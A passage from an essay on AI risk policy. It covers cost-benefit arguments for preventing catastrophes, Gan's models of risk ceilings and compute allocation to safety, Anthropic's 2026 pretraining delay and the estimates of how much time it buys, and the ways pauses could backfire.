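Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a related case with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that the risk of such a catastrophe over the next century is at least 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

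Eliminating this risk would again be worth $100,000 to each American. Spending 1% of output for a decade costs $8,500 a person, so it pays for itself if it removes about a twelfth of the risk. Under Jones's baseline assumptions about effectiveness, the spending would remove only about a thirtieth. People can investigate whether the larger reduction is realistic without agreeing on the value of future generations.

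Shulman and Thornley think governments should rely on this argument rather than the argument from the lost future, which would justify ruinous sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. Most voters would reject such sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the lost future. Governments would fund measures that mainly help distant generations, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation, to the extent that present taxpayers were willing to pay for them.

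### Promising both safety and speed

Regulators might want to cap the danger from AI without delaying its development so long that a rival country takes the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when they can do both. Its scenario starts when AI has fully automated software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of permanently losing control of AI. Gan takes the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

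The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling, close to 1%, and to let no milestone arrive more than 12 months late. Without further protection, the final system's monthly risk would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve that risk 5.8 times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and all 5.8 would take about 17 months, within the 30 months the deadline allows. If research were half as productive, the halvings would take 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

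Gan proposes that the company learn first and develop later, initially devoting all its computing power to safety. Because its supply of computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts developing a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. At the lowest productivity that lets the company keep both promises this way, the risk of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

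Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the 8% is not a forecast. The model does show what happens under each kind of rule if the research is unproductive. If a regulator fixes the permitted risk, the delay gets longer, so a planner who most fears catastrophe should prefer this rule. If the regulator instead fixes the shares of computing power for safety and development, the dates stay the same but the danger increases, so a planner who most fears losing time or a lead should prefer this one.

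A company can also reduce risk without any delay by shifting computing power from customer services to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that giving up 11.5% of the value of customer services during the same period would cut a 75% risk to 51%, or a 25% risk to 14%. The safety work has to come early, because knowledge gained at the start protects against all later risks.

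A pause does not automatically reduce risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of building a more capable system from the danger of having a capable one in use. A pause temporarily stops the first danger, but the second continues. If safety research stops too, the pause prolongs exposure to the system in use without making it safer.

### The pacing decisions of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. In September, Amodei called for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). At the end of November, he proposed legislation and announced what Anthropic would do voluntarily (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He rejects the idea that AI carries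 a fixed chance of disaster and believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", which amounts to claiming that Δ, as used above, is large.

According to Amodei's account, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. *Anthropic CEO reveals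 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on further capabilities.

Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, estimated how much time these measures would provide.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
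|---|---:|---:|
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports delays of a similar size, but it uses the same model, so it isn't independent confirmation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

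These estimates measure time, which is only part of what Anthropic gains. Suppose the launch risk is 20% and falls at a proportional rate of 0.2 a year. Three extra days would lower it by about 0.03 percentage points. If moving staff to safety work raised the rate to 0.22 for two years, the risk would fall by an extra 0.5 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the reassignment could matter far more than the delay.

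Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much delay safety requires. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. If risk falls exponentially, lowering it from 20% to 1% takes 15 years at a rate of 0.2 a year, but only 18 months at a rate of 2. Amodei's plan depends on something like the faster rate, and neither side can yet show what the true rate is.

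Amodei considers a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are great. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

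### How pauses can backfire

Shengjia Zhao, who signed the employees' statement, warned that pacing has to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Development may move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects if the rules exempt national security. Governments may suspect one another of cheating, and a system strong enough to catch it could make the world more authoritarian. A temporary pause could also become permanent, so that nobody receives the benefits.

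We can compare the risk of losing the lead with the gain in safety. Suppose a careful developer faces a 20% risk of catastrophe and could lower it to 15% by pausing, but a careless rival who took the lead would face a 40% risk. If the rival overtakes with probability *q*, pausing is better when

15% × (1 − *q*) + 40% × *q* < 20%,

or when *q* is below 20%. This is one reason a company might want every developer to slow down but refuse to stop alone. The same argument is convenient for any company that wants to keep going, since each can regard itself as the careful one.

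Another danger is that computing power keeps accumulating during a pause. At Gan's growth rate, a developer would have four times as much after a year, and progress could leap forward when the pause ended, giving people less time to adapt to each new system. A pause therefore needs rules for resuming development as well as for stopping it. In Gan's proposed solution, the growth in computing power is an advantage, because the company uses the extra power for safety and keeps to the original pace.

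Most of these objections are weak against paying for safety research, testing systems, or building the means to verify a future agreement. Such work also prepares for the short pause that Bostrom recommends. The objections are strongest against a long pause by one company or country, and weaker against a slowdown that its main rivals join and can check. Bostrom adds that even a failed campaign for a pause could bring more money for safety research, because governments may see funding that research as an acceptable alternative to a pause.
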